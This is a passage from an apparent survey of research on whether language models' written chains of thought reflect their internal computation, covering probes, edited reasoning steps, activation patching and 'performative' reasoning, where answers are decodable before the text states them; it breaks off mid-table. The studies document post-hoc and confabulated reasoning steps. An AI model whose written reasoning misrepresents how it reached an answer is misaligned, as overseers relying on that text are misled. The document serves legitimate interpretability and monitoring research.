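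This is compatible with Kudo and colleagues' results. A model's hidden states can encode a plan to calculate B and then A without encoding either number. Kudo and colleagues probed only for the numbers, so they could have missed such a plan.

The two sets of models also had very different training. Ye and colleagues' models were trained on only one kind of problem, with solutions that never contained an unnecessary step. Information about which quantities the answer requires helps a model predict the first line of such a solution. Kudo and colleagues' models had general training and were given a few worked examples in the prompt. We therefore can't assume that they plan as thoroughly as Ye and colleagues' models, or that their weak results for distractors show how a specially trained model would behave.

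Training can also lead a model to hold intermediate values that it never writes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models trained to replace written reasoning with six "latent thought tokens", which are hidden states with no corresponding words. In a two-step problem with 50 possible intermediate values, a linear probe reliably read the intermediate value from these tokens, but there was no written value to compare it with. The result suggests that the pattern Kudo and colleagues found applies to models that write their steps down, and that other models can learn to work differently.

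### Following hidden states through longer chains

Zhang and colleagues used V-probing to track the correct final answer through the chains of seven models based on Qwen2.5-7B, from the original pretrained model to versions trained to write long chains. They cut each chain at line breaks and probed at each cut, covering up to 5,120 tokens. Their tasks included logic puzzles, deduction problems, competition maths and questions about facts. They didn't test intermediate values.

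Before the chain of thought began, the V-probes already did better than guessing. They were right 60% of the time on the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, against 50% for guessing, and between 92% and 100% of the time on true-or-false deduction problems. Further training usually raised these early scores by less than five percentage points. The largest gain was about 12 points, on the maths problems, where the accuracy of the models' written answers rose by as much as 54 points. Most of the benefit of training therefore appeared after the models began to write.

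As the chains went on, the V-probes' accuracy rose on the harder reasoning tasks and stayed about the same on factual questions. It tended to fall on a deduction task that the models could already solve at the start. The early readings were also weak predictors of whether a particular written answer would be correct, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readings taken after the chain were better predictors, scoring 0.9 in one model on the maths problems.

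Zhang and colleagues then gave one model chains from other sources. With another model's chain, the V-probes' accuracy moved towards that model's level. Rows of dots, repeated copies of the question and chains from unrelated problems didn't help. They conclude that the change comes from the chain's content, not from extra computation alone. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues that the written steps matter. However, a V-probe takes its reading after the model has processed the chain. If the chain states the answer or makes it obvious, the probe's accuracy will rise regardless of the chain's source, so the result doesn't show how much the model worked out beyond what was in the text.

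Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of the upcoming reasoning they could predict from a single hidden state. Their method, Tele-Lens, resembles the tuned lens. A small trained network converts the hidden state, and the model's own output layer turns the result into a prediction. They used it on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model they had trained on the same tasks.

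One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models counted through the sequence in their chains of thought. Just before the last digit, Tele-Lens predicted the final answer with about 51% probability in both models, which is about chance. Just after it, the probability was 97% in the specially trained model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the question, so the models could have looked ahead by one digit, but there was no sign that they did. Xu and colleagues didn't test for the running count, which is the intermediate value here, so the models could have held an accurate count the whole time.

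On questions about facts or common sense, Tele-Lens could often detect some sign of the final answer soon after the chain began. These early readings were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain. Xu and colleagues think the readings reflect a rough first impression rather than a completed line of reasoning. This fits the limit Kudo and colleagues put on their conclusion, since many questions about facts or common sense don't require several dependent steps.

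Tele-Lens also worked best on layers between the middle and the end of the model, such as layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues' V-probes and most of Ye and colleagues' probes read only the last layer, so they may have missed information that is clearer in earlier layers.

Another way to measure planning is to predict numbers that the model hasn't written yet. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) has models write long lists of numbers and uses regression to predict later numbers from earlier hidden states, up to 58 numbers ahead. The score is the share of variation in the later numbers that the hidden state accounts for. This method could suit intermediate values with many digits, where a nearly correct prediction should get some credit. But a hidden state might predict later numbers only because the whole list follows a pattern,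 so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean the model had chosen a particular number in advance.

In Xu and colleagues' specially trained model, the actual token was among Tele-Lens's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally fell for later tokens, but it held up longer on tasks where the chains followed a fixed pattern. It was much lower for their other model, Qwen3-32B, especially on the fixed-pattern tasks, even though that model is several times larger. Training on a task seems to make the wording of the next steps more predictable, but on the counting task it didn't make the final answer readable any sooner.

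## Testing whether a value was computed and used

If a probe reads 5 from the hidden states of the running example, it may have detected only the 2 and the 3 and added them itself. Even if the model did add the two numbers, it may not use the sum. To find out, researchers have to change the written value, the numbers in the question, or part of a hidden state, and see what effect this has.

### Changing the written value

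The easiest value to change is the one in the text. A researcher cuts the chain after "B = 5", replaces the 5 with a 7, and lets the model continue (the edit is in bold):

> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> B = 2 + 3, **B = 7**,

If the model continues with "A = 1 + 7, A = 8", its answer relied on the written 7. If it answers 6, it got B from somewhere else. It probably redid the sum from the question, but it may have used the "B = 2 + 3" still in the chain, or a 5 kept in the hidden states before the edit. The researcher can narrow this down by also changing the earlier line, so that the chain consistently reads "B = 2 + 5, B = 7". An answer of 6 must then come from the question or from something the model worked out while reading the question.

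Some models also correct the 7 openly. This shows that they can detect the conflict, but it is weak evidence about how they use a written value when there is no conflict. The attention experiment by Kang and colleagues suggested that a false number can itself make a model rely less on the text, so experiments that edit values may underestimate how much the model normally uses its written steps.

Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of test on thousands of problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, to solve two kinds of problem step by step. The first was long multiplication, with every digit and carry written out. The second was finding the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total, moving only right or down, with the largest total for each cell written out. For the test, they used products of two four-digit numbers and four-by-four grids. In each chain, they replaced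 one number with another of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish.

In multiplication, the model's result matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or about 74%. The success rate was clearly higher for the grids. The failures in multiplication were of several kinds:

| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: the model skips the written digits in an easy step | 1,291 |
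| Addition: it adds up the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| Reconstruction: a partial product doesn't match its own digits | 496 |
| Copying and other errors | 62 |

The shortcut cases are the clearest examples of an unused written value. In one, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The model adjusted the next digit but left the product unchanged, presumably because it had copied 7967 into the product instead of assembling the product from the digits. Without the edit, the digits would have been correct, and a reader could not have told from the text that the model wasn't using them.

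In an addition error, by contrast, the model may have used the altered number and then added incorrectly. In a reconstruction error, it may have either used that number or bypassed it. So the model seems to have bypassed the written value in 13% to 18% of cases, less than the overall failure rate of 26%.

The design also made the model more likely to rely on the text. When Zhu and colleagues trained it to multiply without a chain, it had trouble even with three-digit numbers, so it had few ways to get the answer without the written steps. Some of the edits also changed the product in the last line of the chain, where the model only had to copy the altered number to succeed.

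### Editing checklists, queries and code traces

Models follow edits to their written steps less reliably when they can solve the problem without those steps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested twelve open models on tasks where the model first writes a structured intermediate step and a fixed rule then determines the final answer. In one example, a Python function adds 1 to its input, calls the result y, and returns twice y. If the input is 3, the model's trace of the program should give y as 4, and its answer should be 8. The researchers changed y to 7 in the trace, so a model that relies on the trace should answer 14.

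They first counted how often the answer followed from the model's own intermediate step. They then counted how often it followed from both the original step and the edited one. Each cell gives these two percentages for three of the larger models:

| Task | Intermediate step | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of points earned | 85 → 75 | 70 → 64 | 83 → 70 |
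| Checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | 85 → 50 | 81 → 59 | 45 → 10 |
| Checking statements about tables | Query to run on the table | 57 → 47 | 47 → 35 | 66 → 56 |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of the variables | 66 → 24 | 60 → 43 | 74 → 16 |

Qwen3-235B, the largest model, was the most consistent on program traces before the edit and one of the least consistent after it. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong coding models work out the result directly from the program, which in the running example would be like answering 6 after reading "B = 7". The grading checklist is harder to bypass. Without a checklist, the models gave the right grade only 27% of the time on average, while they judged 82% of the claims correctly without first answering the sub-questions.

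A model that ignores an edited trace isn't necessarily malfunctioning, because the program does return 8 and the standard prompt didn't specify whether the trace or the code should take priority. But when the researchers told Qwen3-8B to treat the intermediate step as the most reliable source, its score on program traces stayed at 30%. Training it to prefer answers that followed the edits raised that score to 37% and its grading score from 52% to 73%.

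The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for a teacher or doctor who wants to change the final answer by correcting a mistake in a checklist.

In another experiment, eight models had to pass the intermediate step to an external program, which worked out the answer. In most cases, the gap between the two scores fell below three percentage points. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the failures came from difficulty with the last step of the calculation. That may be true of long checklists, but 7 × 2 isn't difficult, and for program traces they favour the explanation that the models bypass the trace. Passing a trace to a tool also only requires copying it, so the result shows that models can reproduce an edited value, but not that they can reason from it.

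### Why a probe can mistake inputs for a result

Editing the text can't test a value that the model never writes, or one it may have computed before writing it. In these cases, researchers have to work with hidden states, and they first need to check that they have found the value itself and not just the numbers used to compute it.

Merin showed how easily the two can be confused. The experiments used two ordinary Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models, which run the same layers up to four times. Merin made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference in a later hidden state must come from that digit. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs.

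Merin subtracted the average hidden state of each set of ten and trained a probe on what remained. At the last token of the prompt, this probe read the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the models and at least 92% in the fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time (chance was 10%), and never more than 52% of the time even with about 45,000 training questions.

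A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. The hidden state contained the digit, but the digit's effect was small compared with the differences between questions. The problem is less severe when prompts differ only in their numbers. On bare sums, the standard probe read both operands at least 96% of the time.

Conversely, a probe may succeed even if the model never computed the value. As noted earlier, even an irrelevant word leaves a trace at the end of the prompt. If the 2 and the 3 also leave traces there, the probe may be able to add them itself and get 5.

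### Merin's protocol

Merin's protocol tests a candidate value against simpler explanations, one at a time. To apply it to B, a researcher varies both operands and keeps the rest of the problem fixed, producing prompts that contain "B = 2 + 3", "B = 2 + 4", "B = 3 + 4" and so on.

The researcher then trains a second probe on a plain record of which digits appear, instead of on hidden states, and measures how well it predicts B. Its accuracy sets a ceiling for what copied inputs could explain, so only accuracy above that ceiling counts as evidence that the model computed B. This accounts for the shortcut described earlier, in which a linear probe does the addition itself, because the second probe can do the same. For B, Merin tests the remainder after division by 5 instead of the last digit, because the sum and difference of two numbers are always both odd or both even, which partly links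 their last digits.

If the first probe beats the ceiling, the model has combined the operands in some way, but not necessarily by adding them. A general mixture of two digits can make their sum and their difference readable at the same time. The next step is therefore to swap the operation. Each family gets a twin in which the plus is a minus, so that "B = 3 + 2" becomes "B = 3 − 2". The researcher removes the effects of the copied digits from the hidden states and measures how much of the remaining variation the sum explains, and how much the difference explains. Two quantities summarise the result:

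> D₊ = share explained by the sum − share explained by the difference, on plus problems
>
> D₋ = share explained by the difference − share explained by the sum, on minus problems
>
> I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a model represented sums more strongly whatever the problem required, D₊ would rise and D₋ would fall by the same amount, so their average, I, would stay the same.

Merin used this test on Ouro-1.4B with word problems, such as one about a girl who has some stickers, gets more and then uses a few. The model never writes how many stickers she has before she uses any. On plus problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4%. On minus problems, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference explained 0.8%. D₊ is therefore 0.2 percentage points, D₋ is 0.7 and I is 0.45. The form each problem needed explained 0.7% on average, and I is about 63% of that,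 calculated from the unrounded numbers.

To decide whether 63% is high, Merin built 420 artificial sets of hidden states. These contained copies of the digits and a random mixture of them, but did not represent their sum or difference separately. Mixing alone produced a ratio of at most 19%. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a pass mark of 30%. None of another 420 artificial sets reached that mark.

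The last step tests whether the model uses the value. The researcher finds the directions in which hidden states vary with B, then replaces the current run's component along those directions with the one from another problem, leaving the rest unchanged. Merin calls this a clamp. If the new component comes from a problem where B = 4 and the current problem has "A = 1 + B", the answer should become 5. The value counts as used if the predicted output appears at least ten percentage points more often than after a similar change in random directions, and the difference is statistically clear.

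A good clamp leaves out the directions that encode the copied operands. Otherwise, a researcher who tries to move B may also move the 3, and the model can use the 3 to calculate a new answer. In one of Merin's tests, clamping changed the B that the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the clamp included the copied digit, and in 2% when it didn't.

### Checking the protocol on known cases

Merin also tested the clamp where the model almost certainly uses the value. When applied one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote B, the clamp made the model write the other problem's B in 61% of pairs, while random directions never did. When applied at B's written digit, which the model needs four tokens later, the clamp changed A as predicted in 81% of pairs.

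A harder check used a value that the model never writes. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the country is the intermediate value. The prompts used 1,038 cities about which the model gave correct answers. Clamping the country's value to another country's at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole hidden state did so in 85%, and random directions had no effect.

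A simple classifier could also identify the country at the last token of the prompt, at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But in the layers that Merin tested, neither the clamp nor replacing the whole state at that token ever changed the answer. A probe at the last token would therefore have found the country, but not the position where the model used it.

The operation swap was less reliable than the clamp. Merin's first version compared the accuracy of probes and failed to detect B just before the model wrote it, because probes could read even random functions of the two operands almost perfectly there. The version described above passed new tests in two models. In small models trained from scratch, however, it gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it there, and it gave one false positive in 270 artificial sets. The clamp gave a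 positive result only where the models used the value. A pass on the operation swap is therefore best taken as evidence that a value is present.

Ouro's result shows that passing the test can still leave much unresolved. The unwritten total followed the operation but accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The total's last digit also equals the last digit of the final answer plus the subtracted number, so the model could have found the answer first. The clamp changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. This effect is too small to conclude that the model used the total, though it shouldn't be dismissed.

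### Re-testing when models compute B

Merin then applied these tests to the claim by Kudo and colleagues that models compute B and A only while writing the chain. He used Qwen2.5-7B and problems like the running example.

When the model answered without a chain of thought, a standard probe read B correctly at the last token of the prompt up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. On its own, this looks like evidence that the model had computed B and stored it for later use.

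To test this, Merin looked at the five tokens between B's equation and the last token before the answer. If the model carries B forward from its equation, the value should pass through these tokens. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, such as the earlier pair with "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" and "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3".

Merin replaced the whole hidden state at all five tokens, after every layer, with the states from the other problem. If those states carried B, the first problem should now give 1 + 4 = 5. Merin tested 1,000 pairs in which the first operand differed and 1,000 in which the second did, and the answer changed this way in only 0.3% and 0.2% of them, respectively. Replacing the states at the differing operand's own token changed it in 90% and 88%. In these problems, the model doesn't seem to carry B forward as a separate value. It reads the operands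 from their own tokens, and it does so late, since replacing the states there stopped having an effect only after layer 23 of 28.

This test could not detect whether the five tokens carried a finished answer, because both problems in a pair have the answer 6 and swapping one 6 for another would change nothing. Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that had different answers. The model gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, below the 10% that Merin had required. Most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. The model may weakly carry the answer, or B together with the number it has to add, before it writes anything. Or Qwen may have memorised which answer goes with which three digits and never compute B as a separate step.

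When the model wrote a chain, a standard probe read B 64% of the time before the chain began, more often than Kudo and colleagues had found. The model had clearly combined the operands, but the operation swap was inconclusive. In control runs, Merin got the same inconclusive result a few tokens before the model wrote a correct B, so the result is not evidence that B was absent.

The clamp helped to explain why, in the short chain "B = 5, A = 6", swapping the hidden state at the end of B's equation nearly always changes the written B. The model was mostly taking the copied operand, 3, from that position and calculating B later, rather than using a value of B already stored there. Swapping only the part of the state that encoded the operand changed the written B just as often, in 96% of pairs, while swapping only B's own directions changed it in 2%.

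Merin's re-test doesn't establish whether Qwen also holds a 5 before it writes a chain. In the small check mentioned earlier, the swap made no difference when the chain restated B's equation. This suggests that the chain doesn't depend on an early value, but there could still be one. The re-test also covered only one of Kudo and colleagues' nine models and one of their five levels of difficulty.

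Merin's results also raise a problem for the 90% threshold that Kudo and colleagues used to decide when a variable becomes readable. At the last token of the prompt, the standard probe read the first operand correctly only 59% of the time, although minimal pairs showed that it was there. The threshold would therefore have classed a number copied straight from the question as unreadable.

### Executed code and values already in the prompt

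The same ambiguity appears with a simpler baseline in tests on computer programs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran Python programs from two public benchmarks and recorded the final value of one variable in each. They tested whether probes could read this value from the hidden states of four code models. The models gave the right value 70% to 75% of the time. The variable's value was also the model's answer, so the results don't directly concern the intermediate steps of a reasoning chain.

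A random guess among the ten possible values would be right 10% of the time. The researchers' test required a probe to be right at least twice that often, and the probes for three of the four models passed, with accuracies of roughly 28% to 37%. But many of the values also appeared in the prompt, and a guess among those would have been right about 31% of the time. None of the probes was clearly better than that.

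Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to test whether the models used the decoded value. When a model had made a mistake, they pushed its hidden states towards that value. This often corrected the answer, but pushing them towards a wrong value corrected some answers too. In the model with the clearest results, the success rates were 49% with the decoded value and 33% with a wrong one. The comparison matters because an intervention can apparently help without supplying the right value.

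On the task with objects in boxes, their probes recovered an object's starting location 54% to 87% of the time, but its current location at most 29% of the time. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't seem to keep a running record of every box.

The probes did much better in a test where the program's final value didn't appear in the prompt. When any of six models gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. But the right value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of these cases, and the probe never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers. The information the probes found had therefore already reached the model's output scores, but another value had scored higher.

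### How much the final answer depends on the chain

Other researchers have tried to measure how much a chain matters as a whole by looking at the final answer. They don't test individual values such as B.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching. They ran a model on a question with a chain and again without one, then copied hidden states from the second run into the tokens of the chain in the first. They recorded how far this reduced the log-probability of the reference answer. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the chain. Their index for each layer is:

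> mediation index = (drop from the chain − drop from the control) / (drop from the chain + drop from the control)

The index is 0 if the control has the larger effect or if both effects are tiny. Hypothetical drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. An index near 1 means the chain's tokens mattered much more than other tokens at that layer.

Eleven models were tested on 20 questions that require combining everyday facts. The average score across layers was low for every model. The highest was 0.12, from a small Microsoft model. Qwen3-8B scored 0.001 and Qwen3-4B scored 0. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained specifically for reasoning, scored 0.08, while the much larger Phi-4 scored less than 0.01.

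Qwen3-4B may still use its reasoning. On these questions, the model hadn't written the "chain", which was a set of facts and sub-questions from the dataset. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also read the chain in an early layer and pass the information to later tokens, so patching the chain's tokens in a higher layer would have no effect. The index is a ratio, so a very small drop can produce a high score if the control drop is even smaller.

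On 20 school maths problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older Microsoft chat model, ranged from 0 to 0.87. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the chain when it finds a problem hard, but their data gives little support for this. Two problems with almost the same initial log-probability, about −9.1, scored 0 and 0.75, and another with one of the lowest also scored 0.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at where in the chain the steps matter most. They altered one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted the steps after it, and measured the model's confidence in the original final answer. Their measure of confidence is a margin, the score for the right answer minus the highest score for a wrong one:

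> loss of confidence = 100 × (margin with the correct chain − margin with the altered chain) / size of the margin with the correct chain

A loss of 50 means the margin halved, and a negative loss means the altered chain made the model more confident. On school maths problems, the average loss was about 97 in Llama 3.1 8B, 96 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 in Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles, it was 21 in Llama, 84 in DeepSeek and −52 in Gemma. Gemma still solved 99% of the puzzles, so it evidently didn't need a correct chain to find those answers.

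The researchers report that the effect of altering a step peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps have little influence or even reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Their step counts don't support this exact range well. In those counts, the peak falls anywhere from 63% of the way through to the last step, which is where it falls for both Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles. The design also makes a late decline hard to interpret, because altering a late step could have little effect either if the model doesn't use that step or if the correct steps before it are already enough to give the answer.

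When Ye, Wong and colleagues compared the runs with correct and altered chains, they found that the overall pattern of similarities between hidden states remained fairly stable, even after the steps had stopped affecting the answer. They conclude that models can continue to represent the logic of a task without using it.

The most striking example is a task in which the model has to predict the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. A probe decoded the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma never gave the right final answer. But the chain of thought includes this number at every step, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may only have recovered a number that was already in the text. The number of open brackets also doesn't determine which kind has to be closed next.

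## When the final answer is settled before the text states it

Most experiments on written reasoning track the final answer, which every problem has and which is easy to score. In the running example, they would test whether the model can already answer 6 before it writes "B = 5". None of the experiments below tests for an intermediate value such as B, so when a model can answer early, they don't show whether it ever represented such a value internally.

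### Cutting the chain after every sentence

Lanham and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. They gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question. They made the model answer after every sentence of a chain, then counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. If further sentences no longer change the answer, they are probably post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after its conclusion was fixed.

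To score a set of questions, they plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the chain the model had been given, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes and larger the later the answer settles. A set of algebra word problems scored 0.44, and an easy school science test scored 0.02. The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring sets.

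These scores were only weakly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. A set of logic questions had the second-highest score, 0.26, although the chain raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point. A chain can evidently change a model's answer from one wrong answer to another, or from a right answer to a wrong one.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter one to change its answer after reasoning. In a separate test on addition, answers with and without a chain of thought matched more often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies less on its chain of thought when it can already do the task without one.

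These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the chains averaged four sentences and the model predates the training that teaches current models to reason at length. The method and the link with difficulty remain more relevant.

### Reading the answer in three ways

Boppana and colleagues repeated the test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and added two other readings. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a chain, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, by:

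- decoding it from the model's hidden states with a probe;
- stopping the chain and forcing an answer;
- giving the text so far to a monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which saw no hidden states.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, barely worked. Averaged over R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, it was right 32% of the time, where chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't keep the answer available at every token. They switched to an attention probe, which looks at all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its simplest form, it works like this:

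> weight of token *t* = e^(**q** · **h**_t) / [sum of e^(**q** · **h**_s) over every token *s* so far]
>
> score of answer *c* = **w**_c · (weighted average of the hidden states) + b_c

Here **h**_t is the hidden state at token *t*, and the probe learns **q**, **w**_c and b_c. Training used chains cut off at random points so that the probe would work on a chain of any length. The probe was right 88% of the time.

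A probe that combines information from the whole text could compute part of the answer itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained another attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak control because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe would fail. Training the probe on a model with random weights would have been more informative. Forced answering is more reassuring, since it uses no trained probe and gave similar results.

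On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the same option a probability above 90% from the end of the question to the end of the chain.

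### The slope measure

To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy along the chain. They took the slope of each curve in every 5% of the chain and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's.

In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the chain, while the monitor's rises from 15% to 95%. If the whole chain has length 1, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, a difference of 0.70. A researcher could have decoded the answer at the start, but it appears in the text only gradually. If both accuracies instead rise from 30% to 90%, the difference is 0, and the answer appears in the text at the same rate as it becomes decodable.

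| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 shows a very clear contrast between easier and harder questions. On the easier ones, which mostly require recall, it seems to have the answer before it starts to write, while on the harder ones it reaches the answer as it writes. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones.

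The measure compares slopes, not levels, so it misses a constant gap. If the probe stayed 50 points ahead of the monitor throughout the chain, the score would be 0, even though the text lagged far behind. The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues allowed it to reply "N/A" and told it to treat a review of the options as neutral. With instructions that encouraged guessing, it might have given the answer sooner.

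The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux and then used unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, so some of the lower early accuracy there could come from the unfamiliar material. Extra training on the harder questions made almost no difference, but it used only 19 of them. For R1, forced answering gave a nearly identical result, which is more convincing evidence against this explanation.

### Model size

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, based on Qwen2.5, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy over the chain was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, at least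 early in the chain.

This fits the 2023 results. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory. The trend isn't smooth, though. The three middle models gave similar curves, and most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, possibly because of unstable training.

In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain while the probes did not, creating a mismatch between the elicited and decoded values of the final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may rely too heavily on whatever it is calculating at that moment. Forced answers alone might therefore lead someone to conclude that these models had lost an answer that a probe could still read.

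### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Such phrases would be for show if models wrote them just as often when the answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues picked out the chains in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 chains qualified. The monitor labelled 2.0% of the steps in these chains as backtracking, reconsidering or suddenly realising something, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

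So these phrases are about twice as common when the model seems unsure. That difference is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's prediction. A model can also write "Wait" when its answer doesn't change.

In individual chains, the text and the probe's prediction sometimes change together. In one chain, R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer had risen to 90%. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched away from that answer.

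The probe's prediction and the written reasoning did not change in a consistent order. In R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the written change seemed to come first. The results also varied a lot with how many steps Boppana and colleagues looked at and how large a shift had to be for them to count it.

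### Stopping once the probe is confident

If the answer is already settled, ending the reasoning early should reduce accuracy very little. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once a probe was 95% confident in the model's answer, and used the probe's prediction instead. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

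The saving on the harder questions is compatible with the finding that reasoning on them is mostly genuine, because the model can do most of its reasoning in the first half of a chain and little in the second. The average can also combine questions on which the model finishes early with questions on which it needs the whole chain.

### Comparing the answer and the text at every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at timing in more detail, using nine open models and seven benchmarks. After each step of a reasoning chain, they made two yes-or-no checks. They counted the model as committed if the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into next-token probabilities, gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it so far.

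The two readings agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about paths through a network of invented categories, to 92% for a small R1-based model on general-knowledge questions. Two unrelated yes-or-no readings would agree about half the time if each were "yes" on half the steps, and more often if both were usually "no". Some of the average agreement could therefore be due to chance, so it doesn't measure how often the text was an accurate guide to timing.

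The exact threshold hardly matters. When Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 instead of 0.3, agreement changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The bigger problem is what the probability measures, for three reasons.

The agreement measure tracks the correct answer, which may not be the one the model gives. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and never mentions the right one, the internal reading and the text reading are both "no" at every step, which counts as full agreement. Li and colleagues found higher agreement on correctly answered questions in the two models for which they report this comparison, so such cases probably don't inflate the average much, but they make agreement hard to interpret on benchmarks where models often fail.

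The logit lens also mostly shows what the model is about to write. In one chain, Qwen2.5-14B had already derived that an expression was at least 16, but the lens probability of "16" was still 0.00. It rose to 1.00 one step later, when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16. A method that checks only one token may also miss answers that span several.

The correct answer can also appear in the text while its probability is low, for example because the written reasoning is only listing the options. On the general-knowledge questions, the answer usually appeared in the text before its probability rose, which is the opposite of the model deciding early.

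Two other methods gave mixed support. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99% of steps but, like the logit lens, it mainly reads the next token. Patchscopes, which has the model put a hidden state into words, agreed with the logit lens on only about 75% of steps. In nearly all the remaining steps, Patchscopes found the answer when the logit lens did not.

### Five types of mismatch

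Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types, with 168,302 detections in total:

| Type | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The readings disagree, and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next | 58.0% |
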